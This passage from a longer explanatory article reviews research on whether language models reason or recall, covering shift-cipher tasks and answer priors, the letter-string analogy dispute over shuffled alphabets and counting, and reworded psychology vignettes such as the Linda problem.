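| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Answer and input | 83 | 2 |
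| Multiplying by a fraction and adding a number | Task | 33 | 0 |
| Sorting words from A to Z or from Z to A | Task | 80 | 32 |
| Encoding a sentence with a shift of 13 | Input | 21 | 11 |
| Giving a public figure's date of birth | Input | 99 | 23 |

The arithmetic task compared two functions of the same form:

f(x) = (9/5)x + 32 and f(x) = (7/5)x + 31

The function with 9/5 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so its inputs and outputs often appear side by side online. The other has no special use. For an input of 328, GPT-4 gave the correct 622.4 for the temperature function, but 457.6 instead of 490.2 for the other. The two functions give different answers for the same input, so the gap might have come from some answers being more common numbers than others. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the test with inputs chosen to make the answers identical. GPT-4 scored 44% on the temperature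 function and still 0% on the other, so task frequency is the better explanation.

Sorting provides a similar check on whether working backwards is simply harder than working forwards. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), and those two orders appear about equally often on web pages. Alphabetical order, by contrast, appears roughly 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

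### Separating the input from the answer

In article swapping, the input and the answer contain nearly the same words in nearly the same order, so an unlikely answer almost always comes with an unlikely input. The drop from 83% to 2% therefore cannot show which of the two matters, although further experiments suggested that it is the likelihood of the answer.

A cipher can separate the effect of the answer's likelihood from the effect of the input's likelihood. When a model decodes, every input is gibberish and only the answers differ in likelihood. McCoy and colleagues confirmed with GPT-2, an older model, that the encoded inputs were about equally improbable in all three sets. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, encoding and decoding are the same operation when the cipher shifts each letter 13 places. Yet GPT-4 scored 51% when it decoded gibberish into likely sentences and only 21% when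 it encoded likely sentences into gibberish. List reversal is also its own inverse, and the corresponding scores there were 97% and 86%.

This comparison assumes that GPT-4 was trained equally on encoding and decoding, which may not be true. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) found that its successor, GPT-4o, spontaneously wrote out the letter mappings when decoding but not when encoding. They suspect that GPT-4o's training covered mainly decoding. The comparison among the three sets of decoded sentences avoids this problem because it involves only decoding.

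Changing the likelihood of the input had less effect than changing the likelihood of the answer. It made no significant difference to GPT-4 in list reversal, Pig Latin or forming acronyms. McCoy and colleagues expected this. They reasoned that an unfamiliar input should matter when the model needs a fact it can learn only by having seen that input, such as a person's birthday, while the likelihood of the answer should matter whenever the model is unsure of the answer.

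### How a likely sentence beats the right one

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(answer given input) ∝ P(answer) × P(input given answer)

P(answer), the prior, is how likely the answer is as text, ignoring the input. P(input given answer), the likelihood, is how probable the input is if that answer is correct. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, the likelihood is zero for every sentence except the right one, so the prior has no effect. A model with imperfect knowledge of the cipher assigns some likelihood to other sentences, so the prior affects its choice.

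Suppose the right sentence ends in "owl" and the ordinary one in "own". With a shift of 13 these words become "bjy" and "bja", so a single letter tells them apart. Suppose also that the ordinary sentence is 10,000 times as likely as text, while the coded letter favours the right sentence by 100 to 1. Then:

P(own given input) / P(owl given input) = 10,000 × 1/100 = 100

The model gives the wrong sentence 100 times the probability of the right one, even though the evidence in the input favours the right one. If the two sentences differed in three letters, each giving independent evidence of 100 to 1 for the right sentence, the combined evidence would be 1,000,000 to 1 and the right sentence would be 100 times as probable as the wrong one.

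This account therefore predicts near misses when a model has learned the cipher fairly well, and answers unrelated to the input when it has hardly learned it at all. GPT-4's results fit this prediction. Its answers were on average 3.4 single-character changes away from the correct sentence at a shift of 13, compared with 68.4 at a shift of 10, where some answers were well-known quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

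The same prior can also produce a large or tiny accuracy gap, depending on how well the model has learned the rule. The table gives the probability of the correct sentence when the only alternative is one ordinary sentence.

| Evidence for the right sentence | Rival 10 times as likely as text | Rival 10,000 times as likely as text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 91% | 1% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 50% |
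| 1,000,000 to 1 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

As a model learns the cipher better, it moves down the table, and the gap between the columns shrinks from 90 points to about 1 even though the prior stays the same. A smaller gap therefore does not show that the model has stopped favouring ordinary text.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that calculates a prior and a likelihood and multiplies them, not that the model does this calculation.

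### Models trained to reason

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version of OpenAI's o1 many of the same tasks, an early test of whether training a model to reason would remove the effect. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It did almost as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 had done on the most likely ones, but the gap between the two kinds of sentences was no smaller than GPT-4's.

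OpenAI did not show users o1's reasoning, but it reported the reasoning's length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. In all four tasks that varied the likelihood of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. The number of tokens can differ even when accuracy is almost the same. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% when it had to join the first letters of the words and 99.9% when it had to join the second letters, which people rarely do, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

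Task frequency affected o1's accuracy less than it affected that of earlier models. o1 sorted words about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but did better in alphabetical order when every word began with "i". It decoded shift ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the correct answers were likely sentences, but did better at 13 when the sentences were less likely.

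Later evidence is patchier. Musawi and Lu used made-up words, which are unlikely answers by design. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, decoded none of them. Its reasoning often included doubts about an answer because the result was not English, and it reached its length limit before giving a final answer. DeepSeek R1's reasoning included similar doubts, but it decoded the one made-up example it received. These doubts have some basis, since people who send coded messages nearly always encode real words.

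*Strategy-Induct* (2026), a study of automatically written instructions, reports that better prompts raised the cipher scores of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and of OpenAI's o3-mini at low effort, which means these models were still making mistakes. However, the study compared different shifts rather than likely and unlikely sentences. A one-sentence shift cipher is probably too easy to produce many errors in the strongest models of late 2026, so the length of their reasoning would be a more sensitive measure.

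### A separate process or a prior on top of a general one

If the probability of the answer affects a model's performance, the model may be handling ordinary and odd answers by different processes, for instance by recalling familiar words and working out the rest. Or it may be using one general procedure for both, with a prior that favours ordinary text. We can't tell which from accuracy alone or from the length of the reasoning. Odd answers would take longer in either case, because they need another process or because the same process needs more evidence to overcome the prior.

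Written steps are more informative because they show where mistakes enter. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode single seven-letter words, writing out each letter before the whole word. At a shift of 13, it got 70% of common words right but only 26% of nonsense words. GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly on the same task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the underlying arithmetic.

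At a shift of 4, the letters GPT-4 wrote out were all correct for 26 of 100 common words and 21 of 100 nonsense words. Its final answers were correct for 53 of the common words and 8 of the nonsense words, so most of the difference arose after it had decoded the letters. It corrected 34 misspelled common words in its final answers, but only one misspelled nonsense word. It also gave wrong final answers for 14 of the 21 nonsense words it had spelled correctly. Prabhakar and colleagues give the example of a model that writes S, T, A, Z and then answers "STAY". Two separate processes would more naturally have produced a difference in the letters too. For GPT-4 with written steps, this is fairly strong evidence that the model uses a general procedure and that a prior then influences the result.

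That explanation is incomplete, however. GPT-4 corrected 19 of 84 misspelled nonsense words at a shift of 13, compared with 1 of 79 at a shift of 4. It cannot have memorised the nonsense words, and they are unlikely under its prior. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that, for this well-known shift, GPT-4 could also decode text directly, without using the written steps.

In Musawi and Lu's tests, GPT-4o decoded every text made of real words at a shift of 3, 80% at a shift of 6 and 68% at a shift of 9. For made-up words, the scores were 28%, 40% and 32%. Musawi and Lu attribute the advantage of real words at a shift of 3 to memorised pairs of plain and coded words. Memorisation probably contributed, since the familiar shift of 3 didn't help with made-up words. But real words also had a large advantage at shifts of 6 and 9, for which GPT-4o is less likely to have memorised such pairs. A tendency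 to produce ordinary words explains that advantage better.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1's pull toward likely sentences may come from generating text, as in other models, or from favoring lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. o1 could be using a general procedure in either case, so the effect that remained is weak evidence that it recited, but good evidence that the wording of an answer can matter to a model that reasons.

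### When the options are decisions

Decision problems usually have no rule that fixes the answer, so a small difference in prior probability can settle it. Suppose the considerations in a dilemma favour one option by 2 to 1 for some model, but the text of the other option is five times as likely. The model will then choose the other option at odds of 2.5 to 1.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the experimenters replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", which means the same thing, GPT-3 gave "Canada" the higher probability.

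Someone who rewrites a famous dilemma usually rewrites the options too. "Uncouple the rear wagon" is a much rarer phrase than "pull the lever", which appears in many discussions of the trolley problem. If fewer responses choose to act in the new version, the model may have lost a remembered answer, or the new option may just be less likely text. Even fixed answer words have this problem. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) points out that a yes/no questionnaire can make a model look violent merely because "yes" is the more probable word.

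Holtzman and colleagues correct for the likelihood of an option by dividing it out:

score = P(option given question) / P(option given a neutral lead-in)

The lead-in can be as short as "the answer is:". Suppose one option has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 after the lead-in, while another has 0.01 and 0.001. Dividing the first number by the second gives scores of 2 and 10, so the second option wins even though it was less probable after the question. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method raised accuracy on a set of commonsense questions from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it on a set of easy science questions from 73.5% to 63.3%. Division can therefore overcorrect, and with a dilemma there is no answer key to check whether it has.

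*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that correcting for synonyms cannot change the choice if the other wordings' total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 could all belong to synonyms of the losing option without reversing the result. A gap this large rules out competition from synonyms, but not a prior in favour of the winning idea.

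An experimenter can instead write options that are equally likely from the start, by matching their length and checking their probability with a language model. But two phrases that are equally likely on their own may not be equally likely after a particular story, and the model used to check them may differ from the one being tested.

Swapping the labels A and B between options shows whether the model is following the label. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that several small models preferred A even when every option was the same placeholder word. They also scored each option by the probability of the same word, "best", after "answer choice A is the", "answer choice B is the" and so on. This weakened the link between a label's prior probability and accuracy in most of the models but did not remove the preference for certain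 labels. Swapping labels leaves the text of each option unchanged, so it cannot correct for one option being the more ordinary phrase.

Giving two medical treatments invented names, such as "dax" and "blicket", may not fully avoid the problem, because a model may prefer one invented word to another. The model also has to remember which name stands for which treatment, which is an auxiliary demand. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked small models which shift had produced strings of random letters. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, yet each model favoured some shifts over others. One version of Google's Gemma 3 strongly preferred a shift of 3, perhaps because Caesar used it. Assigning the invented names to the treatments at random over many trials would cancel out such preferences on average,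 but they could still affect any single choice.

Another control is to remove the story and show only the options. If the model still makes the same choice, it may not have needed the story. But Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of a set of school science questions when shown only the options. When models wrote out a guess at the missing question, the guess matched the original for 83% of the correct answers and 9% of the wrong ones. A model shown only "pull the lever" and "do nothing" could likewise infer that the missing story is the trolley problem.

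The most direct way to separate answer probability from familiarity is to vary them independently, by pairing both the famous story and the new one with common and rare wordings of the same options. If the choice changes with the wording in both stories, answer probability is a good explanation. If it changes only with the story, familiarity is more likely, though the new story may instead have changed the question. A rare wording can also change the moral tone. "Cause the man to fall" is less common than "push the man", but it also sounds less like an attack.

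## Letter analogies in a shuffled alphabet

GPT-3 solved a type of letter puzzle about as well as college students, but GPT models did much worse once researchers shuffled the alphabet. Both sides in the dispute that followed accept that performance dropped. Critics attribute the drop to the models' reliance on familiar material, while defenders attribute it to counting, an extra step that they believe the shuffled puzzles require.

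### The puzzles and the original claim

In a letter-string analogy, one string of letters changes into another, and the solver changes a third string in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people answer that i j k l becomes i j k m, because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet. The answer i j k e also follows a possible rule, "replace the last letter with e", but the studies in this dispute score only i j k m as correct.

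The shuffled version first gives the solver a new alphabet. One begins with x y l k w b f z t n j r, continues with eight other letters and ends with p d i c s e.

If b f z t becomes b f z n, what does p d i c become? In this alphabet n comes right after t, so the last letter has again moved one place forward. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who reverted to the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d.

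In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave puzzles in the ordinary alphabet to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles used six kinds of change: adding the next letter, moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, removing a repeated letter, repairing a broken sequence and sorting. Some also had a twist, such as a third string in reverse order. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds, as they would be if GPT-3 got 64% right and the students 50%. Its lead came mainly from the puzzles without a twist. GPT-3 also did better than students on grids of digits modelled on a well-known intelligence test. In the 2023 journal version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu credited GPT-3 with a very general ability to find and extend such patterns without training on the task.

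De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) gave the materials to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, in a replication under the same title. They confirmed the results for digit grids and for analogies between stories, but not for letter strings, where Mixtral did not do better than people.

### How far the scores fell

In *Response*, a criticism first posted in 2023, Hodel and West (2024) used the shuffled alphabet from the example above and increased the step from one letter to two. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of puzzle. It did about as well as before only on removing a repeated letter and sorting, where the string already contains every letter of the answer.

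Before Hodel and West tested any people, Webb told them that the altered puzzles would probably be much harder for people too. Hodel and West then tested 121 students at the University of Washington, who did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals. That counts against the idea that the altered puzzles are simply harder for any solver. However, Webb and colleagues later tested other people on the shuffled alphabet, and those people did worse with a step of two than with a step of one.

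Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, shuffled the alphabet by different amounts, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 of the 26 letters. They made seven alphabets for each amount, plus two "alphabets" of ten symbols. They recruited 136 people online and gave each of them 14 puzzles. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse when letters moved and much worse with symbols. There were only 40 symbol puzzles, and they covered only two of the six kinds of change, so the averages for letters and symbols are not strictly comparable.

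These people also did better than the Los Angeles students on the ordinary alphabet, and generally better than the GPT models. So whether GPT-3 matched humans on the original puzzles depended partly on which humans took the test.

People are more stable than models mainly on the simplest puzzles. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell extended the study to 263 people and harder puzzles. With one twist, people got 36% right and GPT-4 got 27%, and people also did much worse when symbols replaced the letters. With three twists, the scores were 26% and 20%, and neither people's nor models' scores changed much from one alphabet to another.

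Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension, as Wu and colleagues had done for base 9, by asking the model to name the letter before or after a given letter in the new alphabet. When at least one of the two letters had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99% of the time and the previous letter at least 93% of the time. GPT-3 was right about the next letter 76–85% of the time. GPT-3.5 did well on the next letter but got only 49% of previous letters right when two letters had moved. Hodel and West used a looser check. They gave GPT-3 the shuffled puzzles with a step of one and treated 30% of its original accuracy as enough. GPT-3 reached that level on all but one kind of puzzle.

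*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) compared adults and children with newer models. Each person solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five in an invented list of symbols. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

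| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children aged 7–9 | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The counting explanation does not fit the Greek scores well. The models could list the Greek alphabet on request, and GPT-4o was good at naming the letters before and after a given Greek letter. It should have been able to locate letters in the Greek alphabet almost as easily as in the Latin one, yet its score fell by 22 points. Familiarity explains the drop better, since puzzles of this kind rarely use Greek letters. Part of the drop may also have occurred because the models saw the letters as words, such as "alpha", while people saw the Greek characters.

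Wrong answers can also show what a model was doing. Lewis and Mitchell read about 150 wrong answers each from GPT-3 and GPT-4 and found some that followed the ordinary alphabet instead of the shuffled one. A model that was reciting would make this mistake. Lewis and Mitchell do not say how often it occurred, but the broader category that includes it made up only about a third of each model's errors.

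### Moving a blank in a grid of digits

Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit grids. In a simple grid, the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, which should be filled with 6. The original test always put the blank in the bottom right corner. They put it in a random position in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another. They gave the grids to 301 people and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

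Moving the blank lowered GPT-4's score from 81% to 48%, and GPT-3.5's scores were almost identical. People's scores rose from 72% to 77%. Replacing digits with symbols made little difference, with GPT-4 scoring 79% and people 70%.

The models did worse with symbols in letter strings but not in grids, probably because the letter-string problems depended on the order of the symbols. Lewis and Mitchell had left out the grids in which digits rise or fall, since symbols have no natural order. Unfamiliar characters alone do not seem to be the problem. This result fits both the counting explanation and the familiarity explanation, since an invented order is both unfamiliar and harder to navigate.

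The effect of moving the blank is harder to explain by trouble with counting, because GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine versions of a simple grid. A more likely cause is that the model has to go back and fill a gap. When the blank comes last, the answer is the next thing in the text, which is what language models are trained to produce. Filling the gap could be another auxiliary demand, or the models' success may have depended on continuing a pattern from left to right.

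### The counting reply

Webb and colleagues replied that to solve the shuffled puzzles, the solver must convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, which requires counting the items in a list precisely. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code. It then did about as well as people, whereas it got only 21.7% right without code, far fewer than people did.

In the first version of the reply, the two conditions differed in more than the code:

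- Without code, GPT-4 answered 600 puzzles, half with a step of one and half with a step of two. The prompt told it to give only the answer, and the randomness setting was zero.
- With code, it answered 120 puzzles, again half of each. It could write out its reasoning, and the randomness setting was the default of one.
- The researchers scored the answers with code by hand. If GPT-4 refused to answer, they generated new responses until it gave an answer.

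For comparison, 99 people solved puzzles with a step of one and 97 others solved puzzles with a step of two, six puzzles each.

Writing out its reasoning could have been enough to raise GPT-4's score, so the published version added a condition with written steps but no code. GPT-4 did better in this condition than when it gave only an answer, but worse than people and worse than it did with code. In another control, the researchers told the version that could run code not to do so, and it scored 22.5%, about the same as plain GPT-4, which shows that running code raised the score.

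Webb and colleagues also ruled out a simple form of recall. They wrote new puzzles with another shuffled alphabet because Hodel and West had published theirs before GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 with code did about as well on the new puzzles as on the originals.

The first version of the reply lists GPT-4's errors by kind of puzzle. The table turns them into correct answers out of ten.

| Kind of change | Step of one | Step of two |
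|---|---|---|
| Add the next letter | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Repair a sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4 solved 70 of the 120 puzzles, or 58%. It failed nine of the ten that called for adding a letter two places on. It used code to measure the step in the one it solved, but not in the other nine, where it assumed a step of one. This supports the view that finding letters' positions was a real difficulty.

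GPT-4 got only 6 of the 40 repairing and sorting puzzles right even with code, but 22 of its 34 wrong answers followed another valid rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting. Answers like these also made up 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell examined. They are weak evidence that the solver cannot reason by analogy.

### A side demand or part of the ability

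Solving the example from the shuffled alphabet takes three steps. The solver finds that n comes right after t, works out that the last letter moves one place forward, and then finds the letter after c. With code, GPT-4 could turn b f z t and b f z n into these positions:

6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10

The letters p d i c are at positions 21, 22, 23 and 24 in the shuffled alphabet. The answer needs the letters at positions 21, 22, 23 and 25, and the 25th letter is s, so the answer is p d i s. The program looked up the positions, but GPT-4 decided to write it and found the rule.

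Lewis and Mitchell object that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter, only to understand what "next" means in the new alphabet, which is what they designed the puzzles to test. For a step of one, they seem to be right. The prompt contains the whole alphabet, with the next letter printed right after the current one, and GPT-4 could name it almost every time. Counting is a more plausible obstacle for a step of two. All the models in Stevenson and colleagues' study were worse at naming a letter two places away than at naming a neighbour.

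Webb and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly named the distance between two letters in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were at most two places apart in either direction. They take this as further evidence that GPT-4 has trouble counting. Yet Lewis and Mitchell found that a slightly older GPT-4 could nearly always name the letter one place away. If both results hold for the same model, it has the necessary information about the order but often cannot express it as a number.

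By converting the letters to numbers, the code also turned GPT-4's puzzle from one about an unfamiliar alphabet into an ordinary number sequence. Webb and colleagues accept this but point out that people also solve new problems by turning them into familiar ones, which psychologists call re-representation. In their original paper, they described letter strings as a good test of re-representation, so it can hardly be a side demand here. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 review, likewise lists re-representation among the abilities that the models' drop in performance calls into question.

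GPT-4 deserves credit for converting the letters, because nobody told it to. But in the puzzles with a step of two, it did not always convert them when it needed to. The tool did the look-ups. Whether GPT-4 had the ability in question depends on what that ability includes. It was fairly good at finding a relation and applying it to new material, but without code it largely could not handle a new order, which the people in these studies did without outside help.

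The improvement with code is strong evidence against the explanation that GPT-4 could only repeat letter puzzles from its training text. It is weak evidence on whether finding positions was the only obstacle or GPT-4 has a general skill that works best on familiar sequences. Code would help in the second case too, because it turns the letters into familiar numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that code would raise the score with probability 0.9 if finding positions was the only obstacle, 0.8 if GPT-4 has the general skill, and 0.1 if it could only repeat puzzles. The improvement then favours the position explanation over repetition by 9 to 1, but over the general skill by only about 1.1 to 1.

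Passing the comprehension check also bears on the same choice, but how strongly depends on the score. With 20 letters moved, GPT-3 named the next letter correctly 84% of the time. A puzzle with a step of one needs at least two such look-ups, one in the example and one in the answer. If mistakes are independent, both will be right in 0.84² = 71% of cases, so look-up errors could explain a good part of GPT-3's drop. GPT-4's look-ups were almost perfect, so errors in them could explain very little of its drop.

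The check asks for the next letter directly, but in the puzzle the model has to infer that "next letter" is the relevant relation. Without writing out its work, it also has to do all the steps at once. So GPT-4 may have failed at combining the steps rather than at counting.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could remove the need to count, without turning the letters into numbers, by listing each letter's neighbours in the prompt, for example "after t comes n" and "after n comes j". The model would not be able to use code. If finding positions was the obstacle, the score should recover, but if the model's skill depends on familiar sequences, the score should stay low. Puzzles in the ordinary alphabet would need the same kind of list, because the list is also a hint that neighbours matter.

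In a second test, Hodel and West kept the ordinary alphabet but used a step of two, and GPT-3 did worse on every kind of puzzle except removing a repeated letter. The counting explanation predicts this, but strings with gaps are also rarer in ordinary text than strings like a b c d, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

A better rescue experiment would also offer the tool on problems without the supposed side demand. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, 480 tasks that required finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They presented the tasks both as images and as text, with and without the ability to run Python code. Code raised o3's score on images from 5.6% to 29.2% but left its score on text about the same, at 77.1% without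 code and 75.6% with it. Since the tasks were the same, this is good evidence that o3's main difficulty with the images was reading them. The matching control for letter strings would be to offer code on the ordinary alphabet too.

Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule as well as the answer. On images with code, o3 stated the intended rule in 40% of tasks but produced the right grid in only 29.2%, so its grid score understated how often it had found the rule. On text, the grid score overstated this, because about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, such as the numbers that stood for the colours. The figure for people was about 7%, although roughly a fifth of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

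Asking the model to state its rule would also help with shuffled alphabets. If the stated rule is "move the last letter one place forward in the new alphabet" but the answer is wrong, the model has found the analogy but looked up the wrong letter. If the stated rule is "replace the last letter with n", the model has found a different rule. The stated rule might not be the one the model used, but Beger and colleagues found that it matched the grid in over 90% of the cases they examined.

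*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) scored each letter separately, using three-letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. After two worked examples, a Gemma model moved the first letter back correctly in only 23.6% of puzzles but copied the unchanged last letter every time. The weak point was looking up the new letter, even in a familiar alphabet. This gives the counting side only a little support, since a model can copy an unchanged letter without understanding the analogy.

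*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which Webb co-wrote, looks inside the model instead of at its answers. It identifies a series of three computations that carry out abstract reasoning. If the same computations ran on shuffled and ordinary alphabets and only the last look-up failed, that would support the counting explanation much more than the model's improvement when it uses code does.

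### Reasoning models and counting in 2026

The dispute still rests mostly on results from old models. Lewis and Mitchell did not test reasoning models or have models write out their steps, because the original claim concerned simple prompts. As late as May 2026, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* cited their results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence about language models. Those results provide little evidence about models that write out their working and can run code by default.

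Language models still count reliably only up to a limit. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models sequences of identical items and asked how many there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to the limit and then collapsed. Changing the item or the mark between items could change a model's capacity several-fold. One model counted up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs.

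Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They attribute the lack of improvement to missing landmarks. A model can write "20 so far", but if all the items are the same, that note doesn't show which item it had reached.

The letters of an alphabet are all different, so a model can number them as "1 x, 2 y, 3 l" and use them to find its place again. Dai and Fan tested three models on tasks where distinct items can mark the place in this way, such as following a chain of pointers. The models handled loads up to several times their counting capacity. A shuffled alphabet also has only 26 letters, about half the median capacity, so current reasoning models should be able to number them without code. If they still did worse with a shuffled alphabet than with the ordinary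 one, difficulty with counting would probably not be the reason.

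## The Linda problem and other famous vignettes, reworded

Psychology's best-known vignettes are short stories followed by a question. Unlike the letter analogies, they are famous because many people get them wrong. A model's training text probably contains both the usual mistake and the textbook correction, so the model could repeat either one without working out the answer.

### The Linda problem

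The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the Linda problem in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The problem asks which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

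- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Most people choose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first. With T for "bank teller" and F for "active feminist":

P(T and F) = P(T) × P(F given T) ≤ P(T)

Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because the probability that she is a feminist, given that she is a bank teller, is at most 1. If 5 of every 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and 4 of those 5 are active feminists, the probability that she is a bank teller is 5% and the probability that she is both is 4%.

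Choosing the second option, that Linda is a feminist bank teller, is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman explained it by the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a familiar type. Linda's description fits a feminist bank teller better than it fits a bank teller.

The rule holds for any story, so researchers can write as many new versions as they like and know the right answer to each. However, the right answer is usually the shorter option, so a model could learn to pick it by length without applying the rule.

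### Four possible patterns

A model that picks the feminist bank teller in the Linda problem may share the human bias or may be repeating what most people say. If it picks the bank teller, it may be applying the conjunction rule or repeating the well-known correction to the human error. Testing novel items as well gives four possible patterns of right and wrong answers across the original and novel versions.

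| Error on the canonical item? | Error on novel items? | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model favours whatever fits the story, prefers detailed text, reads the question differently from a logician, or has learned how such stories usually turn out |
| Yes | No | The model repeats the usual human answer, or the novel items are less tempting |
| No | Yes | The model repeats the correction, or the novel items are more tempting |
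| No | No | The model applies the rule, recognises the disguised problem, or has learned to pick the shorter option |

An experimenter can test whether a model just picks the shorter option by replacing "and" with "or". "Linda is a bank teller or is active in the feminist movement" is longer than "Linda is a bank teller" but at least as probable. A model that applies the rules of probability should choose the longer statement, while a model that has only learned to avoid longer options should not.

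The pattern also depends on which new problems the experimenter writes. Jev's results on a famous conjunction problem and its edited version look like a recited correction, but an experimenter who had used one of the new scenarios that Jev always got right would have found no error.

### GPT-3 and the first altered vignettes

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tested GPT-3 on twelve well-known vignettes with its randomness setting at zero. GPT-3 answered six correctly and made a common human mistake on the other six. On the Linda problem, it chose the feminist bank teller. Binz and Schulz added a third option, that Linda belongs to the National Rifle Association, to allow for a mistake that people would not make.

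GPT-3 did better than most people on the cab problem. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness says that the cab in an accident was blue. The witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the cab was blue is:

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12/0.29 = 41%

GPT-3's answer was 0.4, which is roughly the textbook answer. People often neglect how rare blue cabs are and give a much higher figure. On another famous problem, GPT-3 gave the usual human answer. Recall could produce this mixture, since either the human answer or the textbook answer to a problem may have been more prominent in the training text. With only one response per vignette, this mixture is weak evidence.

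Binz and Schulz also altered four vignettes, though not the Linda problem. In two of the four, the change produced a different question:

- They asked for the probability that the cab was black, although the green and blue cabs add up to 100%. GPT-3 said 0.2.
- In a problem about the prices of a bat and a ball, they wrote that the bat costs $1.00 more than the bat. GPT-3 said that the ball costs $0.10, the same wrong answer it gave to the original. Many people would take the change for a typing error and answer the original question too.

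A third alteration, to the Wason card task, is a fairer test because it didn't change the question. The cards showed A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule was that a vowel on one side means an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7. When the same cards appeared in the order 4, 7, A, K, it chose A and K. Both times it picked the A and the last card, so its first answer may have been right by luck. The fourth alteration reworded a set of questions about cause and effect, and GPT-3 contradicted itself.

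### New items and the arrival of ChatGPT

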